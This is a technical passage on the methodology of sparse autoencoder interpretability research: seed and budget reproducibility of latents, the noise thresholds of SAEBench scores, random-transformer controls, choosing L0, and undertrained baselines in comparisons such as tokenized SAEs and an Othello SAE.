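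More updates on the same data can make latents from different runs more similar, at least in a small model. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass over the data), but the average best-match similarity between the decoder directions of different TopK runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It approached 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. So the increase in shared latents from 5 to 50 million tokens could be due to the extra updates rather than the new text.

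The way the trainer discarded activations also makes small budgets look better than they would if the language model had processed only that many tokens. Keeping 1 percent of 500 million tokens means sampling about 10 tokens from each of 490,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the language model still has to process all 500 million. A researcher who wanted to save that computation would process only 5 million tokens, or about 4,900 sequences. Both samples have 5 million activations, but the second comes from a hundredth as many sequences and could easily miss rare features that occur in clusters.

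### Shared starting weights and a missing ceiling

Ghosh and colleagues give the latent numbers for three matched pairs from their ReLU SAEs on Gemma. In two of the pairs, both latents have the same number (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). Latents are numbered in arbitrary order. If two SAEs with 16,384 latents were started independently, a given pair would share a number about once in 16,384 cases. The chance that at least two of three pairs would share one is about one in 90 million, so the runs almost certainly started from the same random weights.

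This makes the counterpart figures hard to interpret. One of the two pairs with matching numbers has a similarity below 0.2, and its latents have different descriptions, one about the word "average" and the other about mathematical formatting, yet both the encoder and the decoder matchings paired them. Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of about 0.08, so even a small remnant of a shared starting direction is enough to give a higher cosine. Some of the 67 to 85 percent of Gemma latents with a counterpart may therefore have one because the two runs started in the same place, regardless of what they learned afterwards.

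Dead latents could inflate even the strict figure. A latent that never activates keeps its initial weights unless an auxiliary loss revives it. If it stays dead in both runs, its directions are identical and it counts as shared. BatchTopK has an auxiliary loss that works against this, but the standard ReLU objective has none. This might partly explain why, after 5 million tokens on Gemma, 28 percent of latents are shared with ReLU and only 2 percent with BatchTopK. Counting matches only among latents that activate on ordinary text would remove the problem.

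Paulo and Belrose describe an earlier case of the same difficulty. They learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared seed.

Ghosh and colleagues compare runs of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a 500-million-token reference, but they don't compare two 500-million-token runs with different seeds, so we don't know how much overlap to expect even between full runs. The 29 percent match after 50 million tokens would be close to the most one could expect if two full runs shared only 35 percent of their latents, but it would be a poor result if they shared 90 percent. By the cost estimate for Gemma-2-2B, a second 500-million-token run would cost less than two dollars at a width of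 16,384.

### When only the seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order, and changed only the starting weights. The activations came from the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M (an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately). Under the strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

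Training SAEs from more random seeds slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline much better than one that goes to zero. Latents that activated very rarely were the least likely to be shared, although many unshared ones activated fairly often.

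Gerasimov and colleagues report more favourable results. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and a budget of 1 billion tokens, and again varied only the starting weights. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. With 64 active latents per token, 52 percent of latents were stable (found in at least 95 percent of runs) and 10 percent were unstable (found in at most 5 percent).

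| Study | What changed | Rule for a match | Matched latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Amount of data | Encoder and decoder above 0.7 | 29% at 50 million tokens |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | Starting weights | Encoder and decoder at least 0.7 | 42% after 8 billion |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Starting weights | Decoder at least 0.7 | 75% after 1 billion |

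The different matching rules explain some of the gap between 42 and 75 percent, because Gerasimov and colleagues don't require the encoders to agree. Their SAEs were also half as wide, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as SAEs get wider. The most useful comparison for judging the short runs is on Pythia-160M, though both of these differences apply there too. BatchTopK SAEs on its residual stream shared only 15 percent of latents with their reference after 50 million tokens, even though they probably had the same starting weights. TopK SAEs on one of its MLPs, with different starting weights, shared 42 percent after 8 billion tokens. So 50 million tokens are probably too few for reproducible latents, whatever the exact ceiling is.

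Longer training helps, but it didn't remove the disagreement between runs in the GPT-2 experiment. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that were unstable fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 percent, or some 1,300. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly. So extra training mostly turns latents that reappear in some runs into latents that reappear in nearly all of them.

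Short training may also explain some of the effect of width. Paulo and Belrose gave SAEs of different widths the same number of tokens, so the wider ones had less training per latent. On Pythia-410M, Liu found that an apparent limit on width disappeared with long enough training, and dictionaries of very different relative widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the similarity of random dictionaries. Liu's measure is an average, so it doesn't show how many individual latents would pass a threshold of 0.7.

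The SAE variant also affects how many features come back. On GPT-2, a ReLU SAE with 62 active latents per token had 0.3 percent unstable latents, but it explained less variance (0.833, against 0.892 for a TopK SAE with 64). Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU. Both studies used different seeds, so identical dead latents can't explain the result. The ReLU advantage that Ghosh and colleagues found is probably real too, even if the shared start exaggerated it. In both studies, allowing more active latents in a TopK SAE improved reconstruction but reduced agreement between seeds.

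### Why some latents never settle

Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same small region of activation space. Any two arrows in a plane can serve as its axes, as long as they don't lie on one line. If no pair fits the activations better than the others, two training runs can describe the same plane with different latents.

They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds found the 80 separate features almost every time, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The theorem's fourth condition clearly fails here, and more data would not fix that.

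The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also accounted well for those in other runs. But the unstable latents span a large space, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65 percent of the full space, compared with about 80 percent for the stable latents. A random subspace of that size would capture around 60 percent of the variance of evenly spread directions. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

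A plausible description of a latent doesn't show that an SAE trained with another seed would find it too. One latent that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two SAEs activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A judge model using that description scored 0.865 at recognising the latent's activations, yet the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automated descriptions could still score well there, but the large group of stable latents disappeared.

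Repeated runs can also produce a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one, and far more of its latents were stable. This method requires several full training runs, but they can share one pass through the language model.

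### When a finding depends on exact directions

High decoder similarity doesn't guarantee that two latents do the same thing in the language model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this separately by removing each latent's contribution and comparing the effects on the output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. A researcher carrying an intervention from one SAE to another should therefore report this share alongside the decoder cosine similarities.

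Analyses that read a circuit from the weights are even more sensitive to direction. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study MLPs that multiply two linear functions of the input together. The weights of such a layer form a table of numbers b_ijk, which gives the effect of input entries j and k on output entry i. With SAEs on both sides of the layer, the strength with which input latents b and c jointly activate output latent a is

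strength = Σ e_i b_ijk f_j g_k

Here e is the encoder direction of the output latent, and f and g are the decoder directions of the two input latents. The formula uses three learned directions, so errors in them multiply. If each has a cosine of 0.7 with its counterpart in a longer run, only 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 of the original strength remains. The rest of the measured value comes from the parts of the directions that differ, and it can be positive or negative.

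All three latents would pass the decoder or encoder threshold in such a case, and the reconstruction could already be as good as it will get. Pearce and colleagues report that low-rank approximations, which keep only a few main input directions, predict many output latents well. A researcher can't infer from loss recovered whether a result of this kind has settled, and would have to repeat the circuit analysis on SAEs trained with a larger budget and another seed.

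## How large a difference in benchmark scores has to be: the 2026 audit of SAEBench

A typical paper on a new SAE variant reports that a benchmark score rose by one or two hundredths. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of the SAEBench evaluations to find out whether differences that small mean anything. He left out absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

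One of the six, sae-probes, was added to the suite after its publication. It is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It also tunes each classifier's penalty on large weights by cross-validation, trying several settings and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) depend on N, the number of latents that the evaluator zeroes. Chanin treats N = 10 as standard, although Karvonen and colleagues used 20 for their main results.

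### Repeating an evaluation on one fixed SAE

Chanin ran every evaluation five times on the Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the evaluation's seed changed between runs, so any spread in the scores is noise from the evaluation. In the interpretability test, for instance, the seed determines which latents go to the judge.

Let s be the standard deviation of the five scores. If a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each, both scores are noisy, and their difference has a standard deviation of s√2. For 95 percent confidence, Chanin multiplies this by 2.78, the critical value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

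smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor is high because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If it were known exactly, the factor would be 2.77 instead of 3.93.

| Score | Average | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Default sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Default sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
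| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, changing the target attribute | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | about 0.04 |

A gain of 0.02 at k = 1 is therefore convincing on sae-probes but not on the default probing test. For TPP, the threshold is larger than the score. The overall RAVEL score averages two parts, one for changing the target attribute and one for leaving the other attributes unchanged. The average varies far less between runs than either part, so the two parts must move in opposite directions. A paper that reports only one part has a much noisier result.

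These thresholds carry over only roughly to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the test on three more and reports that s varies by up to a factor of two. That fits the default probing test, where s was 0.004 on the narrower Gemma Scope SAE, which lowers the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.016. But his tables contain much larger differences. For SCR with N = 500, s was 0.060 on a GPT-2 small SAE and 0.007 on a Llama SAE.

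Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. With S evaluations per SAE, the formula becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t is the critical value for 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.3s for three evaluations and 1.5s for five. Chanin's text has 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from his formula and are so low that too many differences would count as significant. On the default probing test at k = 1, the threshold would still be 0.013 with five evaluations of each SAE.

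### Variation between training runs

The threshold applies to a comparison of two particular SAEs. A claim that one training method is better than another also has to hold when SAEs are trained again with both methods, because the latents partly depend on the training seed. For example, the sparse probing scores of Ghosh and colleagues peaked at 25 million tokens and then fell. The rise and the fall were each above 0.05, larger than any of the sparse probing thresholds, so evaluation noise alone is an unlikely explanation. But this doesn't establish that 25 million tokens is the best training budget, since the peak might move if the SAEs were trained again.

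To measure this variation, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, on 300 million tokens per run. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and the versions differed only in how many nested widths, from one to four, the trainer drew at random for each step. Researchers often use benchmarks to settle small design choices like this one. He then split the variance of each score into variance between the averages of the four versions, between seeds of the same version, and between checkpoints of the same run.

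| Score | Between versions | Between seeds | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, overall | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Default sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In Chanin's simulations of pure noise, the share between versions exceeded 20 percent less than once in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded 20 percent: explained variance, squared error, the cosine similarity of the reconstruction, the share of live latents, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and overall RAVEL. The first three measure nearly the same thing, so there are fewer than seven separate successes.

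RAVEL's place on the list is also doubtful. The simulation treated all 108 observations of a score as independent, but the nine checkpoints of one run share a seed, so their scores are not independent. An F-test on the averages of the twelve runs avoids this problem. Its ratio is three times the variance between versions divided by the variance between seeds, and it has to exceed about 4.1 for 95 percent confidence. Calculated from Chanin's shares, the ratio is about 10 for sae-probes at k = 1 but only about 3 for RAVEL. KL divergence, which missed Chanin's cutoff with a share of 12 percent, would pass with a ratio of about 9.

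On the default probing test at k = 1, a different version scored highest with each of the three seeds. The same happened with SCR and TPP at N = 10. Four equally good versions would produce three different winners 38 percent of the time, so this alone doesn't show that the scores are useless. But a researcher who ran only one seed would have reported a different winner depending on the seed.

The experiment can't show whether the tests are too insensitive to distinguish the four versions or the versions are about equally good. Reconstruction differed consistently between them, but a small difference in reconstruction doesn't necessarily make the latents better or worse. Either way, an isolated gain on a noisy score is poor evidence for a design choice of this size. Even sae-probes results call for some caution, because Goodfire's probing scores also varied between seeds. This is relevant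 to the cosine encoder's probing gain, discussed later.

### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin also evaluated four deliberately different SAEs at 28 checkpoints over 1.5 billion tokens of training. They were one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka SAE at each of two settings, 50 and 100 active latents per token. Scores for reconstruction, both probing tests, automated interpretability and overall RAVEL improved during training, but SCR and TPP scores often got worse. The table gives the change in score per billion training tokens, counted from 100 million tokens onward.

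| Score and SAE | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK, 50 active | +0.010 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| TPP, BatchTopK, 100 active | +0.028 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| TPP, Matryoshka, 50 active | +0.025 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| TPP, Matryoshka, 100 active | +0.039 | −0.021 | −0.046 |
| SCR, BatchTopK, 50 active | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR, BatchTopK, 100 active | −0.033 | −0.066 | −0.060 |

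For both Matryoshka SAEs, SCR also fell at N = 50 and above. At the standard N = 10, the first BatchTopK SAE's SCR score fell by about 0.09 between 100 million and 1.5 billion tokens, roughly three times the smallest reliable difference. An undertrained copy stopped at 500 million tokens would score about 0.065 higher than the same SAE trained on 1.5 billion. Each SAE in this experiment had only one training seed, but TPP fell for all four SAEs at every N from 50 up, so an unlucky run is not a plausible explanation for the declines.

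It is unclear why TPP rises at small N and falls at large N. Training may concentrate each concept in fewer latents. The first ten would then capture more of the concept, but most of the next several hundred would represent other things, and zeroing them would damage the other classes' classifiers too. If so, the decline at N = 500 is not evidence against TPP at N = 10. The problem at N = 10 is that the score is tiny compared with its noise.

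Earlier checks had missed the decline, probably because they ended too soon. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced both scores and tested whether they improved with training. On average they did, and SCR had reached 85 percent of its final value after only 20 million tokens, but the runs ended at 200 million. In SAEBench's own checkpoints, many scores had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens, and only two checkpoints came later, at 150 and 500 million. Both checks could miss a slow decline that follows a quick rise.

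Chanin goes further and writes that the decline at N = 500 implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. His data don't quite support this, because he excluded the untrained checkpoints from the analysis. The 2024 paper has more direct evidence, from a ReLU SAE with random weights that scored relatively well on TPP when no language model filtered out uninterpretable latents. SAEBench's version of TPP also lacks this filter.

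Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to density, because the untrained SAE had about 9,000 active latents per token, while Gemma's activations have only 2,304 entries. With so many active latents, the evaluator can probably find some that happen to point in the direction a classifier uses. Zeroing them would hurt that classifier most, even though no latent has learned anything about the class. The scores with and without the filter began to agree once training had made the SAE sparser. A TPP score is therefore hard to interpret without the SAE's L0.

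Even for SAEs this different, the spread in some scores was not much larger than the jitter in a single SAE's scores. Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs by the typical deviation of a single checkpoint from its SAE's trend. The ratio was 14 for squared error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 4.2 for the default probing test at k = 1 and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Averaging over several late checkpoints would reduce the jitter, but evaluating them takes a lot of computation. For this experiment and the one with three seeds, training the SAEs took about 84 hours on an H100, and evaluating their checkpoints took 500 to 650 hours.

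### Checking scores against known features

A score can be steady and rise with training but still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin used the synthetic activations with 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five variants and seven L0 values from 15 to 45. He measured each SAE's true quality mainly by matching its decoder directions to the known features and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. He then wrote synthetic versions of three benchmarks. In the probing benchmark, for instance, a task is to detect whether a certain feature, or a combination of two or three features, is active.

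The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true quality. The correlation is 1 if the score ranks the SAEs in the correct order and −1 if it ranks them in the reverse order.

| Score | Few latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 (k = 1) | – | – |
| Sparse probing, combinations | +0.48 (k = 1) | – | – |
| TPP | −0.03 (N = 10) | +0.46 | +0.60 |
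| SCR | +0.65 (N = 10) | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did fairly well, but it reached a ceiling with 16 latents, where almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features even though their average cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP scores at the standard setting were unrelated to quality. SCR looks acceptable at N = 10, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the known features.

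Chanin repeated the comparison on three modified versions of the synthetic data, where the correlation for SCR at N = 10 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each version had only five trained SAEs, so the rank correlation could vary a lot by chance. The perfect SAE's poor result is a stronger reason to distrust SCR than these correlations. He recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP, and the evidence against TPP is strong at every setting he tried. Interpretability scores and RAVEL need real text and a real language model, so this test can't validate them.

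In another check, he found that the more reliable scores can fail to detect a useless decoder. He shuffled the decoder directions of a real Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Default sparse probing at k = 5 went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the sae-probes and interpretability scores didn't change. SCR fell to about zero, and overall RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A good sae-probes result therefore doesn't support a circuit analysis that reads decoder directions.

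Chanin also replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep the same L0. The randomized SAE scored 0.744 on default sparse probing at k = 5. The useful range between it and the real SAE is therefore only 0.114, and the smallest reliable difference, 0.012, is about a tenth of that.

### Trained and random transformers

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so its activations contain no learned concepts for an SAE to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such models as controls in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, using Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one control, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they used the weights the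 model had before training.

A judge model scored 100 latents per SAE using fuzzing, in which it reads a description of a latent and passages with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Scores for the trained and randomised versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped across the layers. The gap was wider in the smallest models. In a subset of the experiments, SAEs trained on a billion tokens gave similar results, so a short training budget doesn't seem to be the cause of the overlap.

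A random transformer still gives the same word the same starting vector every time, which seems to be enough for an SAE to find latents for individual words. Such latents are easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues tested this by giving each occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, and scores fell to near chance. They also measured how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties, but in randomised models latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

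The results show that an interpretability score can't distinguish a latent for a word from a latent for an abstract concept. If a new SAE variant gains 0.02 on this score, the gain is above the noise threshold, but it could come from more latents that respond to single words. The results don't show that SAEs trained on real models find only single words.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B with several SAEBench scores. The interpretability score was only slightly higher for the trained model, in line with the fuzzing results. Sparse probing and SCR were much higher, so they depend on something the model learned. Part of that difference comes from the activations themselves, since a classifier applied directly to them reached 94 percent accuracy on the trained model and 84 percent on the random one. TPP was higher for the random model, but they warn against reading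 much into this, because TPP measures changes in accuracy and the random model's classifiers started from a lower accuracy.

### Why a comparison needs several values of L0

Many SAEBench scores depend strongly on L0, and in different ways. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a low L0 often helps interpretability, while a higher one improves reconstruction and the RAVEL and TPP scores, and reduces absorption. TPP scores are better at L0 values above 400. Two SAEs with different L0 values can therefore differ on several scores even if their training methods are equally good.

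Setting both methods to the same L0 removes that problem, but the winner can still depend on which L0 is chosen. Among the SAEBench SAEs with 65,000 latents, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction below an L0 of 100, but between 100 and 500 most variants were about equal. Matryoshka's advantage on absorption, SCR and similar tests was clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200 and often disappeared above that. ReLU SAEs lost to the other variants on five of eight metrics, but at an L0 above 200 they had the best probing scores at k = 1.

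Karvonen and colleagues recommend training both the new method and its baseline at several L0 values from 20 to 200. A consistent lead across them is less likely to be noise than a lead at a single value. The comparison should use the L0 measured after training, since variants with a sparsity penalty often miss their target L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 should not be treated as a free choice, because an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features and reconstruction error hides this. This can happen in a small example with two features, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE that may use only one latent per token. Whenever the second feature is present, the first is also present with probability q.

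- With a correct latent for each feature, the SAE rebuilds (0, 1) exactly. When both features are present, the activation is (1, 1), the SAE has to leave one out, and the squared error is 1. The average error is q.
- If the second latent instead points halfway between the two features, the SAE rebuilds (1, 1) exactly. It turns (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5. The average error is 0.5 × (1 − q).

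The mixed latent has the lower error whenever q is above one third. If two latents can be active, the correct SAE makes no errors, so mixing no longer gives a lower error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the correct features with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The correct SAE would therefore look worse on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity, which is the usual way to compare SAE variants. Training with too high an L0 also produced mixtures, although many latents stayed correct.

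This weakens the case for relying on explained variance, the steadiest score in Chanin's experiment with three seeds. If both SAEs in a comparison have an L0 that is too low, explained variance may consistently be higher for the one that mixes features more.

To find the right L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how strongly decoder directions overlap with arbitrary activations. If each latent stands for one feature, most latents should have almost no overlap with a given activation, because their features are absent. Latents that mix several features overlap with many more activations. The method takes the n-th largest overlap for each activation, with n well above the likely L0, and selects the L0 that makes this overlap smallest. In the artificial data, the selected L0 was the true value, 11. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched the L0 at which sparse probing performance peaked. They conclude that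 most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

That conclusion may not hold for real SAEs, because the artificial features were all at right angles and the SAE had exactly one latent for each. A real SAE may have far fewer latents than the model has features, in which case there may be no single correct L0. In Chanin's later synthetic data, which had four features per latent, the best L0 depended on how quality was measured. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, the match between decoder directions and true features improved slightly or levelled off, but in four of the five variants the latents became steadily worse at activating only when their features were present. The evidence therefore supports testing a range of L0 values more than it supports any single one.

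A comparison that covers all these sources of error is affordable at small widths. Testing two methods at six L0 values with three seeds each requires 36 SAEs. The earlier estimate was $0.50 per SAE of width 16,384 when six share one pass through Gemma-2-2B, so training all 36 would cost about $18. Running the full SAEBench suite once on each would take about 66 hours in total on an RTX 3090 and cost about $13 more.

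## Tokenized autoencoders: a new method against a baseline that had not finished training

Even with a reliable score, several seeds and equal L0, a comparison can favour the wrong method if one of the SAEs stopped training too early. Readers raised this concern about tokenized SAEs, which give the decoder a separate vector for every token in the language model's vocabulary. The method first appeared in a 2024 forum post, *Tokenized SAEs*, and then in a paper of the same title by Dooms and Wilhelm (2025).

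### A lookup vector for each token

A token's activation in the residual stream often resembles the one the language model computes for that token with no text before it. An SAE can therefore lower its error a lot by assigning latents to common tokens. In a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm found that 76 percent of latents activated on at least one token shown alone. A researcher learns little from such latents, because the token is already visible in the text.

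A tokenized SAE leaves the encoder unchanged and adds one term to the decoder:

x̂ = W_D h + b_D + w_token

Here w_token is the lookup vector for the current token. Suppose, for example, that the vector for "bank" is (2, 1) and the activation for "bank" in a sentence about a river is (2.5, 3). The latents then only have to supply the difference, (0.5, 2), which comes from the context.

Each lookup vector starts as half the activation GPT-2 produces for its token when the input is just a start-of-text marker and that token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so computing all the activations takes only about 100,000 tokens of input. An ordinary SAE has to learn the same information during training. A tokenized SAE should therefore learn faster at first, but it may not end with a lower error.

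Dooms and Wilhelm mainly compared tokenized and ordinary SAEs with 12,288 latents on GPT-2 small. At layer 8, after about 300 million tokens, the tokenized SAEs reconstructed as well as the ordinary ones with about 25 percent fewer active latents. At layers 5 to 11, with 30 active latents and about 250 million tokens per run, the tokenized SAEs reached the ordinary TopK SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times sooner.

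They also trained SAEs on Pythia-1.4B for only 70 million tokens. The table gives the relative increase in the model's next-token loss when a reconstruction with 50 active latents replaces the activation.

| Layer | TopK | Tokenized TopK | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge that these SAEs are undertrained, but they saw no sign of the baseline catching up.

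### The wide baseline that a reader asked for

In the comments on the post, Logan Riggs pointed out that the tokenized SAE has about 50,000 more vectors than its baseline. These vectors need no encoder, but they contribute to the reconstruction, so the gain could come from the larger dictionary alone. He asked how the error changed with width when L0 was fixed.

The two researchers had trained ordinary SAEs with up to 49,152 latents, 64 times the number of entries in the activation. Dooms replied that a tokenized SAE with 6,144 latents beat the widest of them. But he had used only 130 million tokens, and the wide SAE was "improving slightly quicker near the end of training". The sweep also had a bug that hurt the new method by leaving the lookup vectors at their starting values. Dooms lacked the compute to rerun the sweep, but his plot included a working version with learned vectors.

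The short budget affected the two SAEs very differently. With 30 active latents per token and no dead latents, each latent would have activated on an average of about 635,000 training tokens in the narrow SAE but only 79,000 in the wide one. If 300 million tokens were just enough for 12,288 latents, 49,152 latents would need about 690 million, based on the scaling exponent that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-2 small. That is more than five times the number of tokens the wide SAE was trained on.

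Riggs proposed a specific test, with 300 million tokens for each SAE:

- an ordinary SAE with about 56,000 latents, 30 of them active
- a tokenized SAE with about 6,000 latents and 50,000 lookup vectors, with 29 active latents because the lookup vector counts as the thirtieth

If the tokenized SAE still performed better, he would consider that a good reason to use it. If the two performed equally well, the tokenized SAE would still train faster, and its 50,000 lookup vectors would already be interpreted. If it performed worse, fixed token vectors would be a poor use of the dictionary.

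Even this test might favour the tokenized SAE. Riggs said he usually saw no improvement beyond 300 million tokens, but the same extrapolation gives about 750 million for an SAE with 56,000 latents. Neither SAE in the original experiments used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, and this omission matters most for a wide dictionary. However, matching the number of vectors isn't perfectly fair to the tokenized SAE, because a lookup vector always has the same strength, while a latent's value can vary.

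Dooms called the suggestion "completely fair" and said he would look into it. His forum comments, collected in *All of tdooms's Comments + Replies*, include no result. Neither the 2025 paper nor the project page by Dooms and Wilhelm includes a comparison with an ordinary SAE of matching size. They have good evidence for an advantage over SAEs with the same number of latents, but they haven't shown whether 50,000 lookup vectors are better than 50,000 additional latents.

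The missing run, training 56,000 latents on 750 million tokens of GPT-2 activations, would take about three hours and cost about 60 cents at the speed and rental price assumed earlier for an RTX 3090. Small models use a GPU less efficiently, but even at a fifth of that speed the run would cost about three dollars.

### An Othello model and a curve that wasn't straight

Undertraining can also make SAEs as a whole look worse than they are. In 2024, Robert Aizi trained an SAE on a small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Simple classifiers trained on labelled positions used the model's activations to detect 180 of 192 facts about the board, such as "this square is empty", each with an AUROC above 0.9. The SAE had 1,024 latents, but single latents reached that AUROC for only 9 of the 180. Aizi concluded that SAEs may fail to find many of the interesting features in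 a language model.

A reader suspected that the SAE was substantially undertrained, partly because of a plot of L0 against unexplained variance for different sparsity penalties. In the reader's experience, such points should lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. More direct evidence came from the number of passes over the data. The SAEs in the plot had made one, while Aizi's final SAE had made four and was clearly better than the curve. The reader suggested training on 10 or 100 times as much data.

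Aizi used 52 positions from each of 100,000 games, or 5.2 million different activations, and four passes over them make about 21 million training tokens. Ten to a hundred times as many would be 210 million to 2.1 billion, which would have been a normal budget by later standards.

But more passes over the same games might have been enough. Aizi had about 5,000 different activations per latent, while in Koriagin and colleagues' Llama experiments, explained variance leveled off with only about 1,200. Othello activations may behave differently, but this suggests training longer on the existing games before generating new ones.

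The straight-line test can warn of undertraining but can't establish it by itself. A poor learning rate or dead latents could also bend the curve, and a uniformly undertrained set of SAEs could still lie on a straight line. The improvement from one pass to four is better evidence, although it doesn't show how much improvement remained after the fourth.

Later results don't isolate the effect of the budget. Aizi raised the count from 9 to 33 by looking at earlier layers and letting the encoder and decoder have separate weights. Another team tried several widths and penalties on a better-trained Othello model and reported results very similar to the original 9, but didn't give its token budget in the discussion. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on the same model and found many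 latents that seemed to reflect the state of the board. They also changed the training recipe and how they scored latents, so longer training may not explain the result.

Some latents may also be missing because it was a mistake to expect latents for single squares. One of Aizi's latents activated when a run of neighbouring squares was white. It describes the board well but fails a test for any single square, and longer training could produce more latents like it.

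### How two training curves can cross

Suppose a new method learns quickly but levels off at a higher error than the baseline. The following curves are invented to show what happens. With t as the token budget in millions, let the unexplained variance be

new method: 0.24 + 0.5/√t

baseline: 0.20 + 1.2/√t

The first term is the error each method approaches with unlimited training, and the second is the additional error from training for too short a time.

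| Tokens (invented example) | New method | Baseline | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.340 | 0.440 | New method |
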